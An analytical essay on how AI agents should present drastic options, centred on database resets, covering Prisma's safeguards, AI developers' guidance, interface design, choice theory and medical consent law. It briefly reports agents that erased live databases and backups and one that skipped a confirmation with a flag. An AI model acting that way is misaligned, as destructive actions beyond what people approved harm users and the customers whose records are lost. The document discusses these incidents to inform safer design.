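This protection had gaps that Madden doesn't mention. According to *yarn prisma 7.9.0*, a copy of later release notes, the check did not cover "db push --accept-data-loss", another command that can destroy data, until version 7.9. That version also recognises more agents, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and Devin, so earlier versions presumably let some of them through. It also removed a ready-made reset tool that Prisma had been supplying to agents. The company now says that agents shouldn't be given a reset in that form.

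Prisma version 8, released in 2026, has no reset command. If the database and the migrations don't match, the error message lists the steps for planning and running the missing migration, so an agent that follows the message will try to repair the mismatch. Since version 7.9, new projects have also included instruction files for agents, which Prisma introduced so that agents wouldn't have to rely on their training data. Version 8 also doesn't use a disposable scratch database. In the 22-table incident, the agent had entered the live database's address where the scratch database's address belonged.

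Madden gives no figures on whether any of these changes reduced data loss, and the post promotes a new product. Many developers also still have the old command. Installing the latest release now gives people version 8 (Prisma, 2026), but Prisma's *Overview* still calls it a release candidate, a nearly final version, and the company fully supports version 7. Prisma's *reset*, the manual page for version 7, documents a flag that skips the confirmation. Prisma's troubleshooting guide recommends a reset for several problems, so agents can still find the old advice.

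Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the database password from connecting directly and running any command. Removing the reset command probably makes the most difference for agents and people who would have chosen a reset only because the tool offered it.

### Approving a list of losses

Developers sometimes need to delete a column or a table, so even a tool without a reset needs a way to get their approval for data loss. Madden calls flags like "--accept-data-loss" "blank cheques". The person who adds the flag may have a single table in mind, but it approves everything the command deletes.

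Version 8 prompts the developer about each loss separately. Suppose a developer renames the field that holds customers' names from "name" to "fullName" and also removes an old table called Legacy. A program that compares the two versions of the schema finds that one field has vanished and another has appeared, so it can't distinguish the rename from a deletion and an addition. With the blanket flag, a developer who only wanted to remove Legacy could also lose every customer's name.

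According to Prisma's *db update*, the manual page for the new command, the tool instead shows the developer one question about the Legacy table and another about the name field. The developer can answer the first with "--delete Legacy" and the second with "--rename User.name:User.fullName", which keeps the names. A general "confirm" flag doesn't count as an answer to either question, and a deletion flag that matches no question stops the run. Madden's post from July described one flag that approved every loss in the current plan, so Prisma has evidently tightened the design since then.

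The separate questions make the developer look twice and present a milder option, the rename, next to the deletion when the developer is choosing. The tool doesn't prompt for changes that lose no data, such as dropping an index, which keeps the number of questions down.

But an agent can answer these questions too. With no person at the terminal, the command fails with an error message that lists the unanswered questions and the flags that would answer them. Madden complained that agents followed the old error messages, and an agent could just as easily copy the deletion flags from this one. The damage should be smaller, since most flags cover one named item and anyone who reads the command can see what it will delete. But somebody still has to read it, and a table name like "Legacy" doesn't show whether the table holds ten test rows or ten years of invoices.

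Itemising losses also doesn't help someone who is connected to the wrong database, as Bila was. To guard against this, version 8 stores a marker in each database recording its schema version, and a migration won't run if the marker doesn't match the version it starts from. Madden says this catches a wrong connection address. The check would miss a live database at the same version as the development copy, which must be common just after a release.

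### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's published guidance on agents mainly covers when they may act. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) says that people should keep control, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, if an agent finds that a company is overspending on software, the company would probably want to approve any cancellations first. The framework also describes an agent that is told to organise someone's files and deletes what it takes to be duplicates.

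Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how users can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. It also describes how Anthropic trains Claude by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. The constitution that directly shapes Claude's training favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

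An agent can comply with all of this and still offer a bad option menu. An agent that lists a reset has paused, asked what the user wants and left the decision to a person. Neither document covers which options belong on the list, how to order them or what the agent should check before writing them. Training a model to pause more often might even put more drastic options in front of users, because a model that would once have chosen the repair without asking now has to come up with alternatives to it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

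OpenAI's rules contain more about the quality of the information users get. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version rests on five values. The most basic is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are honesty, care, minimizing harm and supporting human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how a model should apply each one.

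Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that offers to restore a backup should therefore say if it hasn't looked at it, and "clean state" poorly describes an empty database. Harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. If writing a menu counts as an action, listing a reset has the foreseeable consequence that someone will pick it. Care extends to everyone affected, including the customers whose records are in the database.

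Human agency is harder to apply. It means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could justify a longer list of options, since the database belongs to the user, or a shorter one that the user can take in. The values alone don't determine whether the list should include the reset.

Earlier versions of the Spec had similar aims. OpenAI (2025) listed ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects. Under a still earlier version, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models were supposed to help people make their own best decisions and avoid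 steering them with an agenda. That rule fits the assistants in the book experiments, which were told to promote certain titles, but it fits less well when a model lists a reset out of habit, because there is no agenda to avoid.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Whether a menu should list a reset next to a repair that might fail is a difficult case.

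*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, or "north star", and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The makers of question tools give much more concrete instructions, such as how many options to write and where to put the recommended one. But an instruction to list the recommended option first and label it also applies when that option is a reset.

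### Design measures and their costs

Interface designers have written more detailed advice about destructive actions. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's guidance for web developers, distinguishes two levels of approval. A simple yes is enough for a low-risk change, such as adding a tag to a server, but serious or irreversible actions need an additional confirmation. In both cases, the application should first show exactly which resources the action will affect and whether the user can undo it. The button should name the action, such as "Delete".

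One of Cloudscape's own examples shows how a description can play down a loss. A user asks an assistant to delete a storage bucket, a container for files in Amazon's cloud. The assistant replies that buckets must be empty before deletion, so it will first delete the objects in the bucket, "if any", and asks whether to proceed. The assistant doesn't say how many objects there are or that they will be permanently deleted. But this is the opening message, and the guidance calls for full details before the action runs.

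Cloudscape covers one action at a time, and some of its advice doesn't suit a menu of options. It advises that applications always provide instructions for doing the job by hand when a user declines an action. This helps if the user wants the result but doesn't trust the AI to produce it. But if the user has declined a reset, giving manual instructions would amount to suggesting the reset again, and a milder fix would be more useful.

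An assistant writing a menu decides more than whether to ask for confirmation. The table compares six ways it could handle a reset of a live database.

| What happens to the reset | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves it out | Nobody can pick it by mistake | Someone who needs it may not find out about it |
| The assistant mentions it, but the user can't select it | The user knows it exists, but a stray click or a timeout can't start it | It can still make a lossy fix look moderate |
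| The assistant lists it last and states what it destroys | The mildest fix gets the best position, and the loss is visible | It only works on people who read it |
| The software requires a backup or a dry run first | The user can reverse the mistake, or see it coming | It takes time, and the backup may not work |
| The user has to type a confirmation | Typing interrupts the habit of clicking "yes" | Typing can become a habit too |
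| The assistant offers it only on request | People who ask for it probably know what it does | Beginners don't know what to ask for |

The evidence on each of these measures is indirect. No published experiment seems to have compared them on AI-written menus, and Cloudscape reports no tests of its advice.

The evidence is strongest for describing the consequences. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the screen explained what the action would do. Putting the reset last probably helps less, because people sometimes favour the last option.

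Mentioning the reset without giving it a button should prevent people from choosing it by accident. The compromise effect remains, because restoring a backup can look moderate next to a reset even when users can't select the reset. Explaining that the problem doesn't call for a reset may weaken the comparison, but this is a guess.

Prisma removed its reset prompt in version 6.5 but kept the command, which is roughly the same as offering the reset only on request. Unlike a command-line tool, a chat assistant often goes along with what users propose, so someone who angrily demands a reset may get one with too little resistance. The assistant would still need to state what the reset destroys when the user asks for it.

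A typed confirmation works best if the user has to type something that reveals the mistake. Typing "yes" is little better than clicking a button, but typing the name of the live database might have alerted Bila. An agent can also type the confirmation itself, or skip it with a flag, as the agent in the university laboratory did, so the confirmation has to go through a screen or device that only the person can operate.

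Requiring a backup differs from the other measures because it changes what the option does. Once a working copy exists somewhere safe, a reset is no longer hard to undo, so it is hardly a drastic option any more. It also protects people who don't read the menu. An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose a mistaken reset costs 400 hours of rebuilding records, and a fresh backup takes ten minutes to make and an hour to restore. If one backup in 20 turns out to be unusable, the average cost of a mistaken reset falls to about 21 hours. Nearly all of that comes from the one case in 20 where the backup fails:

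0.05 × 400 = 20 hours.

A trial restore would therefore be well worth another half-hour. The copy also has to be stored where the command can't delete it. When Grigorev's agent destroyed the course platform, the automatic backups were destroyed too.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Prisma's new update command has one, and *Destructive Change Policy*, documentation for the database tool Atlas, describes a more thorough version. Atlas runs the planned changes on a real but temporary database and inspects the result, which reveals deletions that reading the code would miss. Prisma has announced a service that would test a migration on a duplicate of the live database and make a backup immediately before the real run. According to Madden, agents and developers who use it won't need the power to change the live database. A dry run only produces information, so a person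 has to review it or a program has to block changes that would delete data.

Prisma 8 makes that kind of block easier by giving each migration step a machine-readable category: additive, widening, data or destructive. Claude's question tool has no such field for its options. If it did, an application could refuse to preselect a destructive option or mark it as recommended, whatever the model had written.

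Backups and dry runs have few equivalents in private life. An assistant can't restore a damaged friendship from a backup, but an agent with access to someone's email could hold an angry message as a draft until the next morning.

### The database menu, rewritten

Several of these measures fit into an ordinary menu. The two versions below are invented examples for an online shop's live database. The consequences are the same as in the earlier example.

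| Part of the menu | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How should I fix the schema mismatch? | The migration history doesn't match shop-live, your live database. The shop is working normally. What should I do? |
| Option 1 | **Reset database (Recommended).** Rebuilds the structure from the migration files, clean state. | **Repair the history (Recommended).** Keeps all data. It worked on a copy. About an hour. |
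| Option 2 | **Restore backup.** Returns to a known good version. | **Leave it for now.** Changes nothing. Expect about ten hours of workarounds later. |
| Option 3 | **Repair migration.** May fail if the history is badly out of step. | **Restore the 2 a.m. backup.** Deletes 212 newer orders. Re-entering them takes about eight hours. |
| Note | None | I left out a reset. It would permanently delete all 48,000 customer records, and this problem doesn't need one. |
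| If nobody answers | The agent continues on its best judgment | The agent changes nothing |

Most of the improvement comes from what the agent does before it writes anything. It has to check which database it is connected to, whether the shop still runs, how old the backup is and how many records are at stake, and then try the repair on a copy. The checks only read information, so they carry little risk and should take minutes.

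The new question names the live database, so a developer who thought they were working on a test copy can notice the mistake. It also states that the shop is working, whereas the bad version implies that the developer has to fix something immediately, which makes the fallback look worse than it is.

In the bad version, only the repair has a caveat, while the reset and the backup sound safe. Salvi and colleagues found the same pattern in conversations where the assistant sold a sponsored book. The better version describes what each option does to the data and how long it takes. If the repair had failed on the copy, the agent should say so in the description instead, and should probably remove the "recommended" label.

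"Leave it for now" makes the fallback an explicit choice with its own description. It is listed before restoring the backup, even though it takes two hours more, because the developer can change their mind tomorrow, whereas the restore deletes orders immediately. A developer who disagrees with this ranking can see both the extra time and the number of orders the restore would delete. Stating that number also matters because the restore is the harshest fix left now that the reset is off the list.

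The reset now appears only in the note, without the word "clean" or a button. Claude's question tool has no separate space for a note, so the model would have to add the note to the end of the question. A developer who wants the reset can type it into an "Other" field. The agent should then make a backup outside the database, test it and have the developer type "shop-live" on a screen that the agent can't operate.

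The safest fallback here is to change nothing if nobody answers, since the shop is working. That would be wrong for a site losing orders every minute, where the agent might put up a maintenance page or switch to read-only mode while it waits.

The better menu takes longer to read, which would be a nuisance on every trivial question, so the agent should use it only when one of the options could destroy something.

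The same menu would also be wrong for a scratch copy full of test data. Resetting that copy takes a minute and loses only data that a script can recreate, while repairing it takes an hour. The agent could reasonably recommend the reset, as Prisma's older guide does, as long as it has checked which database it would erase.

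## Should an assistant leave a disproportionate option off the list?

The rewritten menu for the online shop leaves out the reset and mentions it only in a note. A developer could reasonably object, since the database is theirs and they never asked the agent to decide which fixes they see. The objection is fairly weak when the missing option would erase 48,000 customer records to fix a mismatch that a repair would also fix. It is much stronger when someone asks about their marriage, because nobody else knows how much the marriage matters to them.

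The simplest reason to leave out a disproportionate option is that nobody can then pick it by mistake. People overlook danger on a screen, as most of Anthropic's testers did. But without hiding the option, an agent can also make mistakes rarer by describing what would be lost, or less harmful by making a backup first. The risk of a mistake justifies omission only where such measures are unavailable or too weak.

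Leaving the option out also avoids implying that the assistant recommends it. If the list includes a reset, a sentence saying that the problem almost never warrants one would correct that impression, but users may then wonder why it is one of only four options.

### Harm without a mistake

People tend to assume that an extra option can't hurt someone who chooses sensibly, because they can always ignore it. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, a class summary, presents this assumption as the target of Gerald Dworkin's 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?*

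Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, draws on Dworkin and on earlier work by the economist Thomas Schelling. One example is a night cashier who can't open the shop's safe. If he could, he would become a target for robbers. Opening the safe at gunpoint would then be the right choice, but he would still be worse off than if he had never been able to open it. A union leader whose members would never approve a pay cut benefits in a similar way, because management has no reason to hold out for one.

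Other options do harm through what they imply. A teacher who offers a student extra lessons suggests that the student is falling behind, and may damage the student's confidence so much that the lessons become necessary. An option can also do harm by forcing a choice. Someone invited to dinner can no longer simply be absent, but has to accept or refuse, and refusing may be worse than never having been invited.

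Velleman argues that a legal right to assisted dying would harm some patients even if, as he assumes for the sake of argument, patients never chose wrongly. Once a patient has the choice, staying alive looks like the patient's own doing, and relatives who bear the burden can ask for reasons. A patient who doubts that any answer would satisfy them may sensibly choose to die, but would have been better off never having the option.

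Most option menus cause a much weaker version of this harm. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to stop arguing with her husband about money, and the list includes "Consider divorce". Staying married now means turning down an option, and she has been given a hint that an outsider thinks the marriage may not be worth saving. But much of the harm Velleman describes comes from other people who know about the option and expect the patient to justify refusing it, and nobody else needs to see the woman's chat.

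At work, people other than the user may well see the menu. If an agent posts its list in a team's Slack channel, a manager could see "Reset database, one minute" and ask why the developer is spending an hour on a repair. The developer then has to defend the repair, even if they already knew it was the right choice.

### When a shorter menu is worth more

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model a person who would rather have fewer options. In the morning, this person wants a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by noon, and may therefore choose a vegetarian restaurant. The value of a menu *A* is

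*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be any item on the menu. The first function, *u*, measures how much the person values an item when it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is at lunchtime. The person eats whatever has the highest total of the two. If that isn't the most tempting item, they also pay for their self-control, and the price is the difference in temptation between the two items.

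Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example in which salad has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 0, fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4.

| Menu | What the person eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |
| Salad and fish | Salad | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 |
| Salad and burger | Burger | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 |

Adding fish to the menu makes lunch worse even though the person still eats the salad, because resisting the fish takes effort. Adding a burger makes it worse still, because the person gives in and eats it.

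Leaving out a disproportionate option makes more sense for angry messages than for database repairs. Someone who decided in the morning to make up with her sister may not want to see a button that night that sends "I never want to see you again". A developer whose third repair has just failed might also prefer not to see an option to reset the database in one minute.

In the model, though, people choose the shorter menu for themselves in advance. That supports giving users a setting that tells an agent never to offer to reset a live database. Software would have to enforce the setting so that it can't drop out of the conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction did. The model gives less support to an agent that shortens the list without being asked, because the agent has to guess what the user would have chosen in advance.

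Kreps had already modelled the opposite preference in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). The people in his model always consider a menu at least as good as any shorter version of it, and they behave as if they were unsure what they will want later. Suppose someone is equally likely to want fish or salad on Friday, and a meal is worth 4 if it suits their mood and 2 if it doesn't. Ordering either dish in advance is worth 3 on average, while waiting until Friday to choose is worth 4.

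Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can't produce that result because it assumes Set Betweenness, which means that combining two menus never gives a menu better than both or worse than both. They chose this assumption to isolate the effect of temptation, and they accept that people could plausibly behave otherwise.

The theories therefore describe different users. The shorter list is better for someone who knows what they want but fears acting against it in a weak moment, while the longer one helps someone who is still working out what they want, as many people are when they ask whether to quit a job.

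The developer knows they want to keep the data and is unsure only whether the repair will work. That uncertainty also makes flexibility valuable, which is a reason to try the repair before the reset. If a repair on a copy fails, the developer can still reset the database, but they can't repair data that was erased without a backup. An agent that leaves out the reset today can add it later if the milder fixes fail, so the developer loses little by not seeing it yet.

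### What omission takes away

Velleman defines paternalism in the bad sense as denying people options because they might use them unwisely. He says his own argument isn't paternalistic, because he objects to harm done by the offer itself. An agent that leaves out a reset for fear that the developer will click on it can't use this defence, since it doubts the developer's judgment, or at least their attention.

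A better defence of leaving the reset off the list is that the developer can still run it if they know it exists. This defence doesn't work for a beginner who has never heard of the command.

Explaining the omission answers more of the objection. Velleman distinguishes two ways of valuing a person's autonomy. One is to give the person as many effective options as possible. The other, which he takes from Kant, is to act only for reasons one could share with the people affected. Silently leaving out a reset fails both standards. A note such as "I left out a reset because it would delete all 48,000 customer records" still fails the first but does well by the second, since the developer can read the reason and reject it.

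Leaving an option out without saying so can also mislead people, who may assume that a list of three fixes is complete. The agent has no good reason to let them believe that, and here too a short note is enough.

Some of the harm of leaving out an option remains even if the user ends up with the same fix. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A developer who considers a reset and rejects it can explain that decision to their boss. If the agent never shows them the reset, it has made part of the decision for them, and some people will mind that.

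Sen also points out that people may have to choose before they have finished working out what is best. For a developer whose site is losing orders, every extra option takes time to compare, which favours a short list. The time pressure also makes it important to include a safe way to wait.

Omission also gives the assistant more power, but in Romer and Rosenthal's model that power comes mainly from leaving out what the person would have preferred. If the assistant lists a repair that works and describes it accurately, leaving out a reset gives it no extra power. However, an assistant allowed to drop bad options may misjudge which ones are bad. If it wrongly believes that repairs corrupt data, it might drop the repair, and a beginner would never know. Assistants should therefore be allowed to omit only drastic options, and should still say what they left out wherever doing so does no harm.

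Less freedom may also be at stake than the objection implies. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, it has some of that value whenever rational people could differ about which option is best. Developers could sensibly differ over whether to repair the shop's database now or live with the mismatch for a week, but it is hard to imagine one who understood the facts preferring to delete the customer records. Sensible people often differ, however, about whether to stay in a marriage.

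### Counting the hours

The most serious objection to leaving out a drastic option is that doing so could fail someone for whom it is right. That risk has to be weighed against the risk that listing the option could ruin somebody else.

Suppose a reset is the right fix in 5% of cases. Half of the users in those cases wouldn't have thought of it, and it saves each of them 20 hours. Averaged over all menus, listing the reset gains

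0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 hours.

Suppose also that 1% of the other users pick the reset wrongly and lose 1,000 hours each. Listing it then costs

0.95 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.5 hours.

Listing the reset causes a net loss of 9 hours per menu on average, even though 99% of the people who should avoid it do. If a tested backup limits the loss from a wrong reset to 10 hours, the average loss from listing it falls to about 0.1 hours, and listing it does more good than harm.

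However, the backup has to be reliable. The table varies only the chance that the backup fails, in which case the user loses the full 1,000 hours. Listing the reset does more good than harm only if the chance that it is the right fix exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Backup | Average loss from a wrong reset | Net effect of listing the reset | Reset must be right in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
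| None | 1,000 hours | −9.0 hours | 50% of cases |
| Fails 1 time in 20 | 59.5 hours | −0.07 hours | 5.6% of cases |
| Fails 1 time in 100 | 19.9 hours | +0.3 hours | 2.0% of cases |
| Never fails | 10 hours | +0.4 hours | 1.0% of cases |

Even a backup that works 19 times out of 20 isn't quite good enough here.

Judging by the last column, an agent can also help the 5% better by examining the database first, which will often show whether a reset is needed. If there is no backup, the agent should list the reset only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This helps the people who need a reset without showing the option to everyone else.

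The 1% mistake rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 5% of users need the reset, as first assumed, and there is no backup, listing it saves time overall only if fewer than about one in 1,900 of the other users pick it wrongly. An ordinary menu is unlikely to be that safe, but a note without a button might be. If the note cut wrong resets to one in 10,000, the time lost would be about 0.1 hours, the same as with a perfect backup. Some people who need the reset would skip the note, but it would still be the better choice if only half of them read it.

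Listing the reset can lose more time than it saves for both experts and beginners, though both amounts are larger for beginners. Experts would usually think of a reset themselves and seldom pick one wrongly. If a tenth of the experts who need one wouldn't have thought of it, and one in 1,000 of those who don't need one picks it by mistake, listing it saves 0.1 hours and loses 0.95. If the figures for beginners are 90% and 3%, it saves 0.9 hours and loses 28.5.

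This calculation counts only the user's hours. It leaves out the customers whose records disappear, and it lets many small time savings offset one disaster, though those savings would do little for a company that has lost its database.

### What doctors have to mention

British courts have decided which options a doctor must mention. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a diabetic woman faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't warn her or discuss a caesarean, and the baby was injured. The doctor said most such patients would ask for a caesarean if she told them about the risk, and she thought that was against their interests.

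The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. Whether a risk is material therefore depends on what the patient cares about as well as on how likely the risk is. Patients can choose not to hear about the risks, and a doctor can withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health. But a doctor can't use that exception to stop a patient from making an informed choice that the doctor disagrees with.

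An assistant that followed the same principle couldn't hide an option on the grounds that a well-informed user would choose it.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable, and the UK Supreme Court settled the question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't mention anti-inflammatory drugs, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home, and his family argued that she should have told him about the drugs.

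The court disagreed and explained the rule with an example. Suppose ten treatments are possible, and the doctor judges that only four are reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment, the doctor needn't mention the other six, even knowing that some competent doctors would offer them. But the doctor must describe all four, including the three they don't recommend, and add "no treatment" if that is reasonable too.

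The family's lawyers argued that this would let a doctor's own values limit what patients can choose. The court answered that a duty to mention everything would force doctors to present treatments they consider unsuitable and would overwhelm patients with information. Doctors afraid of being sued might list every conceivable treatment.

By that standard, an agent could drop the reset from the shop's menu but would have to keep the backup and "leave it for now", even if it strongly preferred the repair. However, a rule that lets experts filter options can also exclude mild ones. The treatment that McCulloch never heard about was mild, and his family believed it would have saved him.

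The comparison with software fails in two ways. A doctor's judgment counts because other doctors with training and experience would support it. A language model's habits have no such support from experts, although an agent's developer could ask experienced database engineers to review which fixes it leaves out. A doctor has also examined the patient, while an agent may write its list before it has looked at the database.

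A doctor's omission, however, takes away more than an assistant's, because a developer can still type the reset command while a pregnant woman can't perform her own caesarean. The court also based a patient's right to decide on the fact that patients risk their own lives. A developer who resets a shop's database mostly risks other people's records, which weakens the claim to see every option. Marriage is closer to medicine in this respect, though a spouse and children also have a stake in it.

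### Not raising an option, and denying it

The Australian state of Victoria applied a much stricter rule to assisted dying. Its Voluntary Assisted Dying Act, in force since 2019, allows some terminally ill adults to get medication to end their lives, but the patient has to raise the subject because their doctors aren't allowed to, as Pursuit's *Ending things on your own terms will soon be a little easier* explains.

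In November 2025, Victoria's parliament voted to end this ban, according to the Premier of Victoria's *A Vote For Compassion And Dignity As VAD Laws Pass* (2025). The ban still applies until the changes take effect on 19 April 2027, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*. Doctors, nurses and psychologists will then be able to raise assisted dying when they discuss end-of-life care.

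*Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for the state parliament, describes the bill as the government introduced it. A doctor who raises assisted dying must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient knows about treatment and palliative care, and their likely outcomes. In effect, the drastic option can appear on the menu only alongside milder ones.

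By June 2025, 1,683 people had died under the scheme, so the ban didn't keep the option from everyone. But that figure can't include people who would have wanted the option and never learned to ask for it. Pursuit describes lack of awareness as the first big barrier for many. Victoria has a count of the patients who asked, but not of those who would have benefited from a doctor mentioning the option.

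The new law lets doctors raise assisted dying but doesn't require them to. Velleman favours the same approach because he thinks no general rule could specify when offering it will help and when it will hurt. A rule that made assistants list every possible option would have the same problem.

Victoria also distinguishes between not raising assisted dying and refusing to answer questions about it. Doctors who conscientiously object will be able to decline to discuss it, but if a patient asks, they must at least explain that another practitioner may be able to help and give the patient contact details for the state's information service.

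Similarly, an assistant can choose not to volunteer the reset in the shop's menu. If the developer then asks, "Can't I just wipe it and start again?", it should answer that they can and explain what they would lose. It could still insist on a tested backup before running the command itself. Refusing to discuss the reset would be a mistake, because a determined developer would look up the command and run it, probably without a backup.

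If the agent has left an option out and the developer asks, "Are those all my options?", the agent is lying if it says yes. It is also lying if it tells someone that a database can't be reset when it can, or that they have no way out of a lease when they do. Saving a user from a bad choice doesn't justify the lie, because the user then can't correct the assistant's judgment if it's wrong.

Velleman would go further than Victoria's law and let doctors withhold assisted dying even from patients who ask for it. His reasons don't transfer well to assistants, because his patients are asking for help to die, while the developer has only asked what is possible.

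### A test for the list

These arguments lead to a test an assistant could apply before it writes a menu. The assistant should list a drastic option if the user could undo it, if nothing milder would solve the problem, or if the user has asked for it. Otherwise it should leave the option off the menu, but mention it in a note unless doing so would cause harm.

An agent should count an action as reversible only if it has checked that it can undo it, for example by restoring the backup once. It should also check whether any milder option would work, because a fix can exist and still fail. So if an intruder controls a server and a clean-up is unlikely to work, the agent should list wiping the server as an option.

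The agent should also be surer before it lists an option when more of the loss would fall on people who have no say, and it should explain the option more fully when the user knows less. The table applies the test to the shop's database and to two people who ask for advice about their husbands.

| | The shop's live database (reset) | A couple who argue about money (divorce) | A husband who has been violent (leaving) |
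|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Only with a tested backup | Not easily | Often, but the act of leaving can be dangerous |
| Would something milder work? | Yes, the repair worked on a copy | Quite possibly | Probably not |
| Who else could lose? | 48,000 customers | The husband and any children | Any children, who may also be in danger if she stays |
| What might the user not know? | That a reset erases the data | Very little, since everyone knows about divorce | How to leave safely, and who can help |
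| If the user hasn't asked | Leave it off and say so in a note | Leave it off without a note | Tell her that she can leave, and how to get help |
| If the user asks | Explain the loss and make a backup first | Discuss it openly | Help her plan, with a helpline or other professionals |

The assistant should tell the developer that it left out a reset, which is useful to know, but it shouldn't tell the couple that it left out divorce, because that would still raise divorce as an option. The couple also loses very little if the assistant says nothing. Listing an option helps people who wouldn't have thought of it, and nearly all married people have already thought of divorce.

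The woman whose husband is violent may well have thought of leaving too, but she may not know how to do it safely, so an assistant that doesn't mention leaving could do her serious harm.

The hardest part is telling the two women apart, since either might write that she and her husband "argue about money". The test leads to opposite answers for them, so the assistant should first ask what happens when the couple argues.
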